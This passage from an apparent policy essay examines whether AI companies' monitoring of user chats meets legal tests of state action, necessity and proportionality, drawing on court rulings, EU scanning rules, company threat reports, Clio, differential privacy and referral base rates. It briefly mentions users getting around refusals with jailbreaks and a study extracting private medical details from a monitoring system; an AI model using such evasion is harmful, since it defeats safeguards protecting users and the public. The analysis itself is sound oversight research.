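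The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people from unreasonable searches by the state, so the rechecking raises a Charter issue only if it counts as the state's act. In *R. v. Buhay* (2003), where security guards found marijuana in a bus station locker, the Supreme Court of Canada asked whether the search would have happened in the same way without the state's involvement. The Court found that the search was private because the guards had acted on their own. It said that general encouragement to help detect crime would not usually turn a private search into the state's act unless the police intervened in the particular case.

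Under this test, a court would probably treat the rechecking as OpenAI's own act. The minister named no suspect and issued no order, and OpenAI had its own reasons to recheck, including a lawsuit by a victim's family and damage to its reputation. The minister's request also did not cause the rechecking if OpenAI had already begun it.

The argument about causation is weaker than it looks because the government's pressure on OpenAI had started earlier. Hannaford (2026), writing for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian advocacy group that opposes such measures, reports that ministers summoned OpenAI's safety staff to Ottawa in February. The government considered whether to ban ChatGPT, force the company to change its policy or regulate the whole industry, and OpenAI changed its referral policy soon afterwards. A user whose old chat reached the police because of the recheck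 could argue that the company would not have reopened it without those threats.

Several changes would make that user's case much stronger:

- The government orders the recheck, or attaches a penalty to refusing it.
- Officials choose the search terms or the threshold for a referral.
- The police ask about a particular person's chats.
- Government experts read the chats themselves. Solomon asked specialists from the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess OpenAI's safety protocols, which is a different matter from reading conversations.

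A European minister who made the same request would face a stricter test. In *M.M. v. the Netherlands* (2003), a woman recorded her own phone calls with a lawyer at the suggestion of the police, who set up the recorder. The European Court of Human Rights held the state responsible because it had made a crucial contribution to the recording. Simply asking a company to recheck a year of chats might not count as a crucial contribution, but also supplying the criteria for the check could.

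*Buhay* also gives users some protection after a private search. The guards put the marijuana back and locked the locker, and the Court held that the police then needed a warrant to open it. Canadian police therefore cannot rely on a company's earlier search as readily as American police can under *Jacobsen*.

Governments can also put pressure on companies by suing them. In September 2026 British Columbia sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco, alleging negligence and an unsafe product, as TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports. If a company scans more chats because it fears paying damages, the law treats it as serving its own interests, even when the claimant is a government. This leaves a gap in the protection, because the state can bring about more surveillance without ordering it.

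### A statutory duty to monitor

If lawmakers required AI companies to monitor users, the reasoning in *Rosenow* would no longer help the companies, because they would not be free to stop looking. De Mello Barreto suggests the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 as a model for such a law. The Act made American banks keep records of customers' identities and transactions and report transactions above a set value. The Supreme Court upheld it in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). De Mello Barreto says it survived partly because the government needed legal process to obtain the records, the duties covered specific categories of transaction, and the records had a clear connection with law enforcement.

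An AI law along these lines would cover a short list of catastrophic dangers, such as biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. Software would look only for defined signs of these dangers, and the company could not send unflagged conversations to the government in bulk. De Mello Barreto also proposes deletion deadlines, a ban on using the data for lesser crimes, independent oversight boards and a right for users to sue over improper access. One argument for going beyond a duty to report is that some companies may stop looking if they must report whatever they find. Another is that a user banned by one company can move to a competitor.

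The precedent supports less than it may seem to. The Court did not decide the depositors' challenge to the rules on reporting domestic transactions, because no depositor had shown that they made transactions large enough to report. Two justices in the majority warned that significantly extending the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions, since financial records can reveal a person's activities and beliefs. De Mello Barreto accepts that chats are more intimate than bank records and that courts may demand stronger safeguards for them.

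Monitoring chats also requires more judgement than reporting cash deposits. A clerk can tell whether a deposit exceeds $10,000 without forming any view of the customer, but a company has to interpret a chat to decide whether it is dangerous. The closer banking parallel is the suspicious activity report, which requires a bank to watch for odd behaviour and judge it. Congress created that duty in the 1990s, long after *Shultz* was decided in 1974. *Shultz* is therefore decent authority for making AI companies keep logs, but much weaker authority for making them read what users write.

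### The EU's rules on scanning for child abuse

The EU has taken a middle course for messaging services by letting companies scan for child sexual abuse material under certain conditions. Companies need this permission because the ePrivacy Directive would otherwise forbid the scanning. A temporary exemption from 2021 expired on 3 April 2026, after the European Parliament rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*. The Council, which represents the member states, approved a replacement on 23 July, with Hungary voting against and Belgium abstaining, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26* (2026). The replacement, Regulation 2026/1881, applies until 3 April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

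The regulation's preamble states that voluntary scanning by companies interferes with the privacy of all users of the service, and that such limits on their rights must be lawful, necessary and proportionate. Here the EU's legislators applied the surveillance tests to private companies in so many words. The Council of the EU document sets out the conditions, which include these:

- The technology must be the least intrusive available, and software that scans text may detect suspicious patterns but must not be able to work out what a message is about.
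- A person must confirm a suspected new image, or a suspected attempt to groom a child, before the company reports it.
- The company must tell users about the scanning and give them a way to complain.
- It may keep data on a suspected case for no more than 12 months.
- It must publish yearly figures, including the number and rate of false positives.

According to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), companies must publish those figures from 1 February 2027. The regulation covers only communications between people, so an ordinary chatbot conversation probably falls outside it. Even if it were covered, a chatbot company would struggle to meet the condition on text, because the language models that now check chats interpret their meaning. The other conditions would be easy to apply to chatbot companies.

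A permanent law is still under negotiation, and the next meeting is due on 8 December 2026. The Parliament wants searches to target particular users, require approval in advance and look only for known material. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) summarises a leaked German cable, according to which at least nine governments want companies to be free to search for new images and grooming as well. The negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages. But a German lawyers' association warns that the Irish presidency of the Council has proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning, Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*.

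The association also argues that mass surveillance without suspicion remains unlawful even when companies carry it out voluntarily. Akalin and Giaretta question how voluntary the scanning would be. The Council's draft would still require companies to assess and reduce the risk of abuse on their services, and because no company can eliminate that risk, the safest way to show compliance is to scan more. Supporters reply that scanning helps to identify and rescue children. That is a strong reason to allow some scanning, but it does not settle whether a company must scan everyone.

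### The voluntary route

Where no statute applies, a company can adopt the tests voluntarily. The usual framework is the *UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the Principles, states have a duty to protect human rights, including privacy, and companies have a responsibility to respect them wherever they operate, whether or not national law requires it. A company should assess how its activities affect people, act on what it finds, track and report the results, and help remedy any harm it causes. For a chatbot company, this would mean assessing a new classifier before launch, consulting people it is likely to flag by mistake, and offering them a proper appeal.

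The obvious objection to the principles is that they create no court or penalties, so a company can endorse them in public and ignore them when a classifier proves useful. Outside scrutiny helps a little. Independent assessors periodically review members of the Global Network Initiative, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, but they look mainly at how companies respond to governments and much less at scanning for a company's own purposes. A published promise can also become legally enforceable, since the US Federal Trade Commission can take action against companies that deceive consumers, but this gives companies a reason to promise little.

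Business customers are in a better position than people with free personal accounts, who have to accept the terms on offer. A bank or a university that buys an AI service can write the assessment, the retention limits and the appeal into its contract, and a court will then enforce them.

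## Showing that the monitoring is necessary

A company can have published rules and a lawful basis for its monitoring and still not need it. Necessity comes down to three questions:

- Is the aim specific and serious?
- Does the monitoring serve it?
- Would something less intrusive serve it as well?

The broad heading of "safety" fails the first question, while "stopping phishing emails" is specific enough for an outsider to test the other two.

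### Strict necessity

The European Court of Human Rights set a demanding standard in *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016). Two staff members of a Hungarian watchdog organisation challenged a law that let an anti-terrorism police unit secretly monitor people with the justice minister's permission. The police could apply to monitor "a range of persons" without showing that those people had any connection to a terrorist threat. The Court found a violation of Article 8.

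The Court held that secret surveillance is "necessary in a democratic society" only if it is strictly necessary both in general, to safeguard democratic institutions, and in the individual operation, to obtain vital intelligence. Hungarian law required the police to tell the minister why they needed to monitor someone. The Court considered this inadequate because the police did not have to supply facts that the minister could use to check their argument.

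Strict necessity is a much higher bar than usefulness. Reading every chat on a service would be useful for almost any aim, since it would eventually turn up something. Under strict necessity, the police have to show what they would lose without the surveillance. The judgment quotes a 2013 report by Frank La Rue, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, who wrote that states should not use surveillance while less invasive techniques are available or untried.

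An AI company that adopts this standard has to justify both the programme and each use of it. It might show that it needs to scan for weapons requests in general and still have no good reason to open a particular chat. To help meet the second requirement, the company could show the reviewer only the flagged passage at first. The reviewer would open the rest of the conversation only if the passage was not enough to reach a decision, and would write down why.

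### What the threat reports show

The main public evidence that monitoring works is companies' own reports of misuse they have stopped. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements, translate messages and estimate how much money they could take from each victim. OpenAI banned them. It thinks they were probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but it based that estimate on what the scammers typed, which it could not verify.

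Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, influence campaigns, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

These cases show that monitoring can catch criminals. They are much weaker evidence that it is necessary, because the companies chose which cases to publish. Anthropic picked the 832 accounts from a larger number because it had enough detail about them, so they may not be typical even of the attackers it caught. The published cases also leave out the attackers whom monitoring missed and the harmless chats that staff read.

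A ban also doesn't show that scanning everybody's chats led to it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and open sources, as well as its own detection tools, among the origins of its leads. Duroy and Scheinin found the same weakness in the British case studies on bulk interception, where investigators often seemed to have had a suspicion already.

In the most striking case in OpenAI's report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. Monitoring exposed an operation with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, but OpenAI did not prevent the campaign. The case is better evidence that monitoring provides intelligence than that it prevents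 harm. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reports that attackers increasingly seem to use several AI models, which limits what any one company can see or stop.

Companies could make these reports more useful by stating how each investigation began, whether account data alone would have exposed the misuse, and the age of the oldest chat investigators needed. Even totals across all cases would help an assessor decide whether a company needs to read chats and how long it needs to keep them.

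### What happened with child-abuse reports

The United States has tested detection by companies on a large scale for almost thirty years. When a company learns of child sexual abuse material on its service, the law requires it to send a report to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford Internet Observatory study of the system, draws on interviews with 66 people from companies, the police and civil society, and on a three-day visit to NCMEC.

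Many of those people called the system enormously valuable, and it does lead to the rescue of children. But the police were overwhelmed, and the volume of reports was only part of the reason. The observatory's summary, *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, describes two reports, each about one person uploading one illegal image. Investigating one might turn up nothing more, while investigating the other might reveal that the person is currently abusing a child. An officer couldn't tell from the reports which to investigate first.

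Many companies left important fields in their reports blank, often because executives would not assign engineers to automate filling them in. After the *Ackerman* ruling, NCMEC hesitated to tell companies what good reports contained, because its instructions might have turned private searches into government searches. Companies only had to preserve reported material for 90 days, and it was often gone by the time the police asked for more.

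Some of this has improved. The REPORT Act, which became law in May 2024, extended the 90 days to a year and required companies to also report the online enticement and sex trafficking of children. Total reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, according to the campaign group Fight the New Drug, partly because companies could now bundle reports of the same viral image. The total was 21.3 million in 2025. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* states that more than 10 percent of the industry's reports still lacked enough information to work out where the offence took place.

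AI companies sent some of the least useful reports. Amazon's AI division sent over 1.1 million in 2025, mostly from scans of training material for its models rather than from users' chats, and the police could not act on any of them. Amazon had designed the system not to retain the content or any information about the user, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). More than 90 percent of reports from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were also unusable at first.

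Senator Chuck Grassley questioned eight companies in April 2026, and in August NCMEC wrote to him that all eight had significantly improved. Amazon reviewed its reports and found that 99.6 percent were false positives (*Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, 2026). It now has people confirm what its web scans detect before it reports anything. NCMEC's letter is good evidence that reports have improved, but it does not show how many more children the police have reached.

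So far, the figures support scanning uploaded files much more strongly than scanning everyone's conversations to detect child sexual exploitation. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page counts about 182,000 reports from 2025 in which users possessed, made or tried to make abuse images with AI. In about 175,000 of them, the user had uploaded or altered an existing file. Only about 3,000 further reports concerned other uses, such as exploitation through chat. These numbers depend on what companies look for.

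### Refusing, checking and deleting

The least intrusive safeguard is for the model to refuse harmful requests, since it has to process each request anyway and nobody else needs to see it. But people can sometimes get around a refusal with a jailbreak. De Mello Barreto argues that companies therefore need monitoring to respond quickly to the first signs of misuse and stop the same person from trying again. Refusal also depends mainly on what is in the conversation, so it misses a harmful project that someone has split among several accounts.

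A company can go further by having a classifier check each message, block the dangerous ones and keep nothing. This stops some requests that the model would have answered. However, the company then can't compare today's request with last week's, and it has nothing to review if a user complains about a wrong block. The police also need some information about an incident, as Amazon's unusable reports show. That is a reason to preserve the reported item and its source, but not everybody else's chats.

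Keeping chats for a short period lets a company look for patterns over a few days or weeks, but the company needs to justify the length of that period. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for between six months and two years, partly because the directive did not base the period on objective criteria. An AI company should be able to give such criteria for its own period. If investigators almost never open a chat more than two weeks old, for example, the company has no good reason to keep unflagged chats for thirty days.

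A company that stores chats also exposes them to uses it never intended. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, points out that the same conversation can end up with the police, a government agency, an opponent in a lawsuit or a hacker.

### Clio

Some monitoring aims to understand how people use a model, and for that a company may not need to read individual chats at all. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find patterns across millions of conversations. Suppose a man asks Claude to write to his landlord, Mr Okafor, about damp at 14 Mill Lane. Clio would handle the chat like this:

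1. A model notes features of the conversation, such as its language and topic. It has instructions to omit private details, so it might write "draft a complaint about housing conditions".
2. Software turns that description into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and groups it with similar descriptions.
3. Another model reads a sample from each group and gives the group a title and a summary, again without private details.
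4. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts, and a further model removes any summary that still looks private.
5. Clio arranges the remaining groups under broader headings, and an analyst browses them on a map.

The analyst would see a group of conversations about tenants' complaints but not Mr Okafor's name. In a test, Clio put 94 percent of 19,476 invented chats in the right broad category, compared with 5 percent for guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final summaries. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

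When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and can link the results to individual accounts, though only a few authorised staff may see them. Used this way, Clio exposed a network of accounts that were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, so a classifier checking one conversation at a time would not have flagged any of them. Staff investigated the accounts and removed them.

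Clio can therefore replace much of the human reading, but an assessor has to ask which version a company is using. Both versions still need the original chats. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

### Privacy guarantees that can be proved

Clio's privacy depends on models following instructions, which they don't always do. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio with invented medical chats. It found that an outsider who already knew a little about a person could extract that person's medical history in up to 65 percent of cases. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring further protections.

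By August 2026 Anthropic had renamed the system Anthropic Insights and used it to let three outside research groups each study about 250,000 conversations. According to Anthropic, the groups saw only aggregated results, which Imperial College London audited for privacy. The auditors could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider outsiders who plant their own chats in the data.

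*Differential privacy* offers a stronger assurance. It adds random noise to an analysis so that the published result would be almost as likely if any one conversation had been missing. For a method M, two datasets x and x′ that differ by one conversation, and any set of possible results E, the rule is:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here ε, the "privacy budget", limits how much one conversation can change the odds, and δ is a small allowance for failure. A lower ε means more privacy.

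At Google, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built *Urania*, a version of Clio that satisfies this rule. Urania adds noise when it groups conversations and counts each group's members, then drops groups whose noisy counts are too small. A model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and Urania adds noise to the keyword totals. Another model writes the summary from the most common keywords alone, without access to the conversations, so it can't repeat Mr Okafor's name. Later work has produced alternatives, and *SHIP* (2026) compares five methods that give this kind of guarantee.

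The protection can be very strong. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Urania on 2.1 million Gemini conversations with a total privacy budget of at most 0.04. Since e^0.04 is about 1.04, and leaving δ aside, including one conversation could raise the chance of any particular result from 10 percent to at most 10.4 percent. Urania's guarantee covers a conversation rather than a person, so someone with ten conversations in the data has less protection. It also applies only to the output, and Google still holds the original conversations.

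The same arithmetic rules out using the method to catch a lone attacker. Suppose a safety team wants an alarm that goes off 90 percent of the time when one particular chat about a biological weapon is in the data. With a privacy budget of 0.04, the alarm would also have to go off at least 86 percent of the time when that chat is absent. Better software could not fix this, because the guarantee requires hiding the influence of any single conversation.

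### Chats that the provider cannot read

On 13 May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, a mode for its AI assistant on WhatsApp. Conversations run in a secure environment designed so that Meta cannot see them, and Meta does not save them. WhatsApp can tell that someone opened an Incognito Chat but not what they asked or what the assistant answered, according to ChatAI's *WhatsApp's New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* (2026). Christakis calls it the first mass-market case in which a chatbot's design, rather than a company's promise, enforces confidentiality.

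Christakis also raises the obvious objection that a company cannot step in to prevent harm if it cannot see the conversation. If a user describes a plan to hurt somebody, no reviewer will read it and nobody can warn the police. eWeek's *WhatsApp's Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* raises the related problem of how anyone can scrutinise an AI system when even its maker can't see what people asked. If the assistant gave dangerous advice, Meta might learn of it only if a user complained.

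One reply is that safeguards can still work when the company cannot read conversations. The model can still refuse or suggest a crisis line, and a classifier could run inside the secure environment and block a reply without telling anyone. The classifier could also send a very limited alert, as in OpenAI's Private Safety Processing for business customers. The company can still act on user reports, payment records and outside tips.

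These replies work well for the ordinary questions that make up most chats, but less well when the user is a determined attacker. Someone trying hundreds of jailbreaks in a sealed mode leaves the company no record of which one worked, so it can't repair the weakness. A sensible compromise is to offer chats the company can't read with a model that could give a weapon-maker little help, and to keep some means of detection for a model that could give a lot. Incognito Chat already weakens the argument that a consumer chatbot can't work unless its maker can read every conversation.

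### Biological weapons and spam

Suppose a company proposes to scan every chat, keep all of them for 30 days and have staff read those that the software flags. The result of the necessity test depends on whether the purpose is to stop people developing biological weapons or to stop spam.

| | Biological weapons | Spam |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Preventing attacks that could kill very large numbers of people | Preventing junk content and fake comments |
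| Public evidence that monitoring helps | Limited; Anthropic reports disrupting some biological misuse | Good; Clio and OpenAI have both exposed spam operations |
| Less intrusive means | Refusal and instant blocking stop many requests but miss a project split into harmless-looking parts | Sending limits, account data and grouping of similar requests catch most of what matters |
| If the company misses someone | The harm may be irreversible | It can ban the account later |
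| Result | Passes for highly capable models, with conditions | Fails |

The evidence that monitoring works is better for spam. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes a comment-spamming operation that apparently came from the Philippines, and Clio's keyword network is a clear success. But spammers have to repeat themselves to make money, which makes them easy to find by less intrusive means. Software can group similar requests within a day or two, and staff need to open only a few chats from a suspicious group, so keeping everyone's chats for a month adds little.

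A person seeking a biological weapon may need only one good answer. Aggregate analysis can't reliably find that person, and a single blocked request may not distinguish them from a vaccine researcher. A specialist may have to compare several requests made over days or weeks, which is a real reason to keep them for a while. The programme would still need narrower terms than the company proposed:

- It covers only models that could give serious help, since keeping chats with a model that knows no more than a textbook would prevent very little.
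- The software looks for defined signs of weapons work, and only specialists read what it flags.
- The company deletes unflagged chats as soon as they are too old to help reveal a pattern, and tests whether 14 days would work as well as 30.
- Nobody uses the stored chats to look for spammers.

The case for keeping chats for 30 days remains the weakest part. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that, apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its Fable or Mythos models. That may mean the safeguards on its most capable models work, or that Anthropic has missed the people who got past them. A company that wants to keep chats for a month should publish how often older chats have helped.

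## Weighing the intrusion against the benefit

A scan may be the least intrusive way to find a would-be attacker and still do more harm than good. Proportionality is the test for this, but a company can easily claim to have balanced privacy against safety without doing so, or without revealing what it compared.

Judges in English courts must show their reasoning in four steps, which the UK Supreme Court set out in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013). In the summary given in *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023), the first three steps cover the same ground as the necessity test, and the fourth is to decide whether the measure strikes a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests.

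People who follow the same written steps can still disagree. In *Bank Mellat*, Lord Reed and Lord Sumption disagreed about less intrusive means and about the fair balance, but a reader can see exactly where their reasoning differed. Janjeva and colleagues also cite a study in which legal experts' policy preferences seemed to affect whether they judged an action proportionate. An assessor should therefore write down the facts on both sides before deciding.

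### What goes on each side

Five facts determine how serious the intrusion is.

| Fact | A small intrusion | A serious intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the content | A request for a recipe | An account of suicidal thoughts |
| Number of people | Accounts that used a stolen card | Every user |
| Depth of history | One message | Three years of chats |
| Who reads it | Software that discards the result | The police |
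| Consequence of an error | An unwanted crisis-line number | Armed officers at the door |

A reviewer who sees more of someone's history may make fewer mistakes but also learns more about them. OpenAI says signs of danger can be spread across messages or buried in ordinary conversation, and it has tested "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks of self-harm or violence that become clear only over time. Such a summary could save an innocent user from a mistaken referral, but it also creates a new record of that user's worst moments.

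The benefit of monitoring depends on the gravity of the harm, its likelihood and the share of it that the monitoring prevents. Companies can easily describe the gravity of a harm such as a school shooting. The share prevented is much harder to estimate, because many people who plan violence never carry it out, the police would have caught some of the others anyway, and a report to the police does not always stop an attack. Janjeva and colleagues add that extra surveillance brings diminishing returns. At some point, more surveillance reduces harm too little to justify the added intrusion, although nobody can say exactly where that point lies.

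### The CETaS framework

Janjeva and colleagues wrote their report for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. They interviewed 14 people, mostly from government and law enforcement, and drew up about fifty questions, grouped under six factors, for agencies that analyse data automatically. Here is one question for each factor, with an answer that a company scanning chats for planned violence might give.

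| Factor | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Could the volume be reduced? | Yes. The software checks the current chat and opens older ones only after a flag |
| Results | Will the results alone inform decisions? | No. Nobody bans or reports a user on the strength of a score |
| Human inspection | Is the expected amount of reading feasible? | With 100,000 flags a week and five minutes for each, the company needs about 210 full-time reviewers |
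| Tool design | How does the company monitor performance? | It tests the classifier every month in each major language |
| Data management | What are the deletion rules? | The score disappears when a reviewer dismisses the flag |
| Timelines and resources | How urgent and grave is the harm? | A threat for tonight justifies acting on less certainty than a vague threat |

Janjeva and colleagues designed the questions to find weak points and direct scrutiny to them, not to produce a score, and several of their interviewees feared that a formula would create false confidence. The most useful questions for a chatbot company concern what happens after the first result, such as whether it leads to the collection of more data or feeds automatically into a second system. A violence flag might raise an account's risk score, which might then lower the threshold for the next flag. Each step could look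 modest in its own assessment, so Janjeva and colleagues recommend tracking the cumulative intrusion from connected systems.

The framework is incomplete for this purpose because it deals with data that British agencies have already collected, and the people interviewed rarely or never mentioned the volume of data or how intrusion grows with the number of people affected. Both are central for a service with 100 million users.

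An earlier CETaS study, quoted by Janjeva and colleagues, found that intelligence analysts regard a missed threat as the most serious error and tolerate more false positives under pressure. An AI company criticised for failing to report a killer has the same incentive to lower its reporting threshold. Before the next crisis, it should record its reasons for the threshold it sets.

### Whether a scan that nobody reads is an interference

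Only software will ever read most users' chats. If the assessment gives that intrusion no weight, it can ignore nearly everyone on the service and consider only the people whom the software flags.

The argument for ignoring them is that people lose privacy only when someone who can understand the information gets hold of it. If a program checks the woman's question about her sister's ex, finds no threat and discards the result, nobody has learned anything about her. The British government argued similarly in *Big Brother Watch* that the only meaningful interference occurred when the agency selected a communication for examination. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed, reaffirming that merely storing data about someone's private life is an interference, even if the data is in code that only a computer can read.

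Germany's Federal Constitutional Court went further in *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018), which concerned police cameras that check passing cars against a list of wanted plates. The court held that the check interferes with the rights of every driver, even if the plate does not match and the system deletes it at once. It had held the opposite ten years earlier, but changed its position because the police check everyone deliberately, as the only way to find the few they want.

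The Federal Constitutional Court then considered how serious the interference was. It was much less serious because the comparison took seconds and, when a plate didn't match, nobody learned the result and the system kept no trace of the driver. But it was more serious because the cameras checked an indefinite number of people who had given no reason for suspicion. Both points apply to a chat classifier, although a chat reveals far more than a number plate.

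The English Court of Appeal reached a similar result, with less sympathy for the people scanned, in *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020). A man had objected to cameras that compared his face with a police watchlist. The court accepted that his rights were affected but called the impact negligible, and added that it did not gain weight because many others shared it: "It is not a question of simple multiplication." Critics cited by Janjeva and colleagues reply that such a system places a whole population under surveillance, and that an individual complaint can't capture this.

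The EU's Court of Justice treats automated analysis as a serious intrusion in itself. In *La Quadrature du Net and Others v Premier ministre and Others* (2020), which concerned French rules, it held that a state may make phone and internet companies analyse everyone's traffic and location data for signs of terrorism only while it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. A legal assessment from the German Bundestag (2021) infers that a state may not permanently use automated analysis of communications to detect ordinary crimes, including those involving child abuse images. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2006) had set a similar limit on police searches of databases for possible terrorists after the September 11 attacks. It required facts pointing to a specific danger, such as an attack in preparation, and held that a general threat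 of terrorism was not enough.

These rulings bind states, so they do not directly forbid a company from scanning its own service. But they show that European courts generally accept that even an automated scan is an interference, and disagree mainly about how serious it is.

That is the better view, for reasons that go beyond precedent. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, argues that the consequences of scrutiny matter more than whether a computer or a human does it. If software reads a chat, infers that the user is suicidal and locks the account, the user has suffered a loss even though no person knows about it. Kerr (2019), in *Schrödinger’s Robot*, also rejects the generally accepted view that machines don't matter to privacy law because they are not sentient. The argument that machines don't understand what they read was stronger when the machine was a keyword filter. A language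 model that can summarise someone's marriage problems is harder to dismiss as a sorting device, whether or not it understands them.

The contrary view, that an automated scan intrudes little, still deserves some weight, because a chatbot has to process the message anyway and a check that leaves no record adds little to that. An assessor should count the scan as a small interference if the software deletes the result immediately and nothing happens to the user. The interference is more serious if the company keeps the score, infers something sensitive such as an illness, or lets the software act on its own.

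### A hundred million users

Suppose a service has 100 million weekly users, of whom 100 are planning serious violence. Its classifier catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags only 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. Those figures sound impressive, but in one week they produce this result:

- The classifier flags 90 of the 100 people planning violence.
- It also flags about 100,000 people who are not.
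- Of the 100,090 people flagged, about 0.09 percent are planning violence, or roughly 1 in 1,100.

Reviewers then read the flagged chats. They uphold 81 of the 90 true flags and 1 percent of the false ones, which is 1,000 people. The company refers 1,081 people to the police, and 7.5 percent of the referrals are correct. If the reviewers uphold only 0.1 percent of the false flags, the company refers 181 people, and 45 percent of the referrals are correct.

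The calculation can be written as a ratio:

correct referrals ÷ wrong referrals = (P × c × k) ÷ (Q × f × r)

Here P is the number of people planning violence and Q is the number of other people. The classifier catches a share c of the first group and wrongly flags a share f of the second. Reviewers keep a share k of the true flags and wrongly keep a share r of the false ones. With the original figures, the ratio is 81 to 1,000. Changing one number at a time shows which one affects the ratio most.

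| Change | People whose chats reviewers read | Correct referrals | Wrong referrals | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,090 | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| The classifier catches all 100 planners | 100,100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| Reviewers wrongly pass 0.1% instead of 1% | 100,090 | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| The classifier wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 | 10,090 | 81 | 100 | 45% |
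| There are 1,000 planners instead of 100 | 100,900 | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |

The 90 percent detection rate, which a company would probably advertise, hardly affects the share of referrals that are correct. Raising it to 100 percent would increase that share by less than one percentage point. Of the numbers a company can control, the classifier's false positive rate matters most. Cutting it tenfold improves the accuracy of referrals as much as having reviewers wrongly refer a tenth as many of the harmless chats they read, and it also spares 90,000 people a week from having a stranger read their chats.

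Most referrals will be wrong unless the classifier and reviewers together wrongly refer fewer than about one innocent user in a million, because only one user in a million is planning violence. Referrals are more likely to be right if the company concentrates on a group in which planners are more common, such as people whom a relative has reported. This is a statistical reason to require reasonable suspicion before an investigation.

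The reviewers' error rate is probably the most optimistic assumption in the example. The false flags they read are the innocent chats that look most like a plan, such as a thriller writer's research or an angry joke about a boss. Reviewers would also see more than a thousand false flags for every true one, which is tiring and leads them to expect flags to be false. If they then dismiss flags too quickly, they will also miss real planners.

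The EU's system for screening airline passengers offers a comparison. EU law requires airlines to send passenger records to national police units, whose software compares them with databases and risk criteria. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union noted that in 2018 and 2019 at least five out of six people the software identified were wrong matches. The Court still upheld the system, partly because the system had found some dangerous passengers and partly because a person must verify each match. The campaign group EDRi argues in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* that this error rate should have been ample evidence that the software was unsuitable. A 2023 commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog observes that the Court never specified how many false positives would make a system disproportionate.

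A chatbot company should be cautious about relying on that judgment. Up to 1 in 6 of the airline matches were correct before anyone checked them, while only 1 in 13 of the referrals in the first version of the example are correct even after review. The Court also found that the airline system left the essence of privacy intact because the records mainly concerned air travel and the law prohibited the processing of sensitive data. Chats, by contrast, can cover any part of someone's life, and many of them are sensitive.

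The benefit also depends on how many attacks the referrals prevent, not only on how accurate they are. Suppose one in ten of the planners would go on to attack someone, and the police can stop half of the attackers they hear about. The 81 correct referrals then prevent about four attacks. For each attack prevented, the company wrongly reports about 250 people in the first version and about 25 in either of the improved versions. These assumptions are invented, and a company should replace them with its own evidence, but it can't judge proportionality without some assumption of this kind.

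The wrong referrals also reduce the benefit. Police who receive 1,081 reports and find nothing in the first fifty may give the rest low priority, as happened with poor reports of child abuse images. The share of attackers they stop could then easily fall from half to a quarter.

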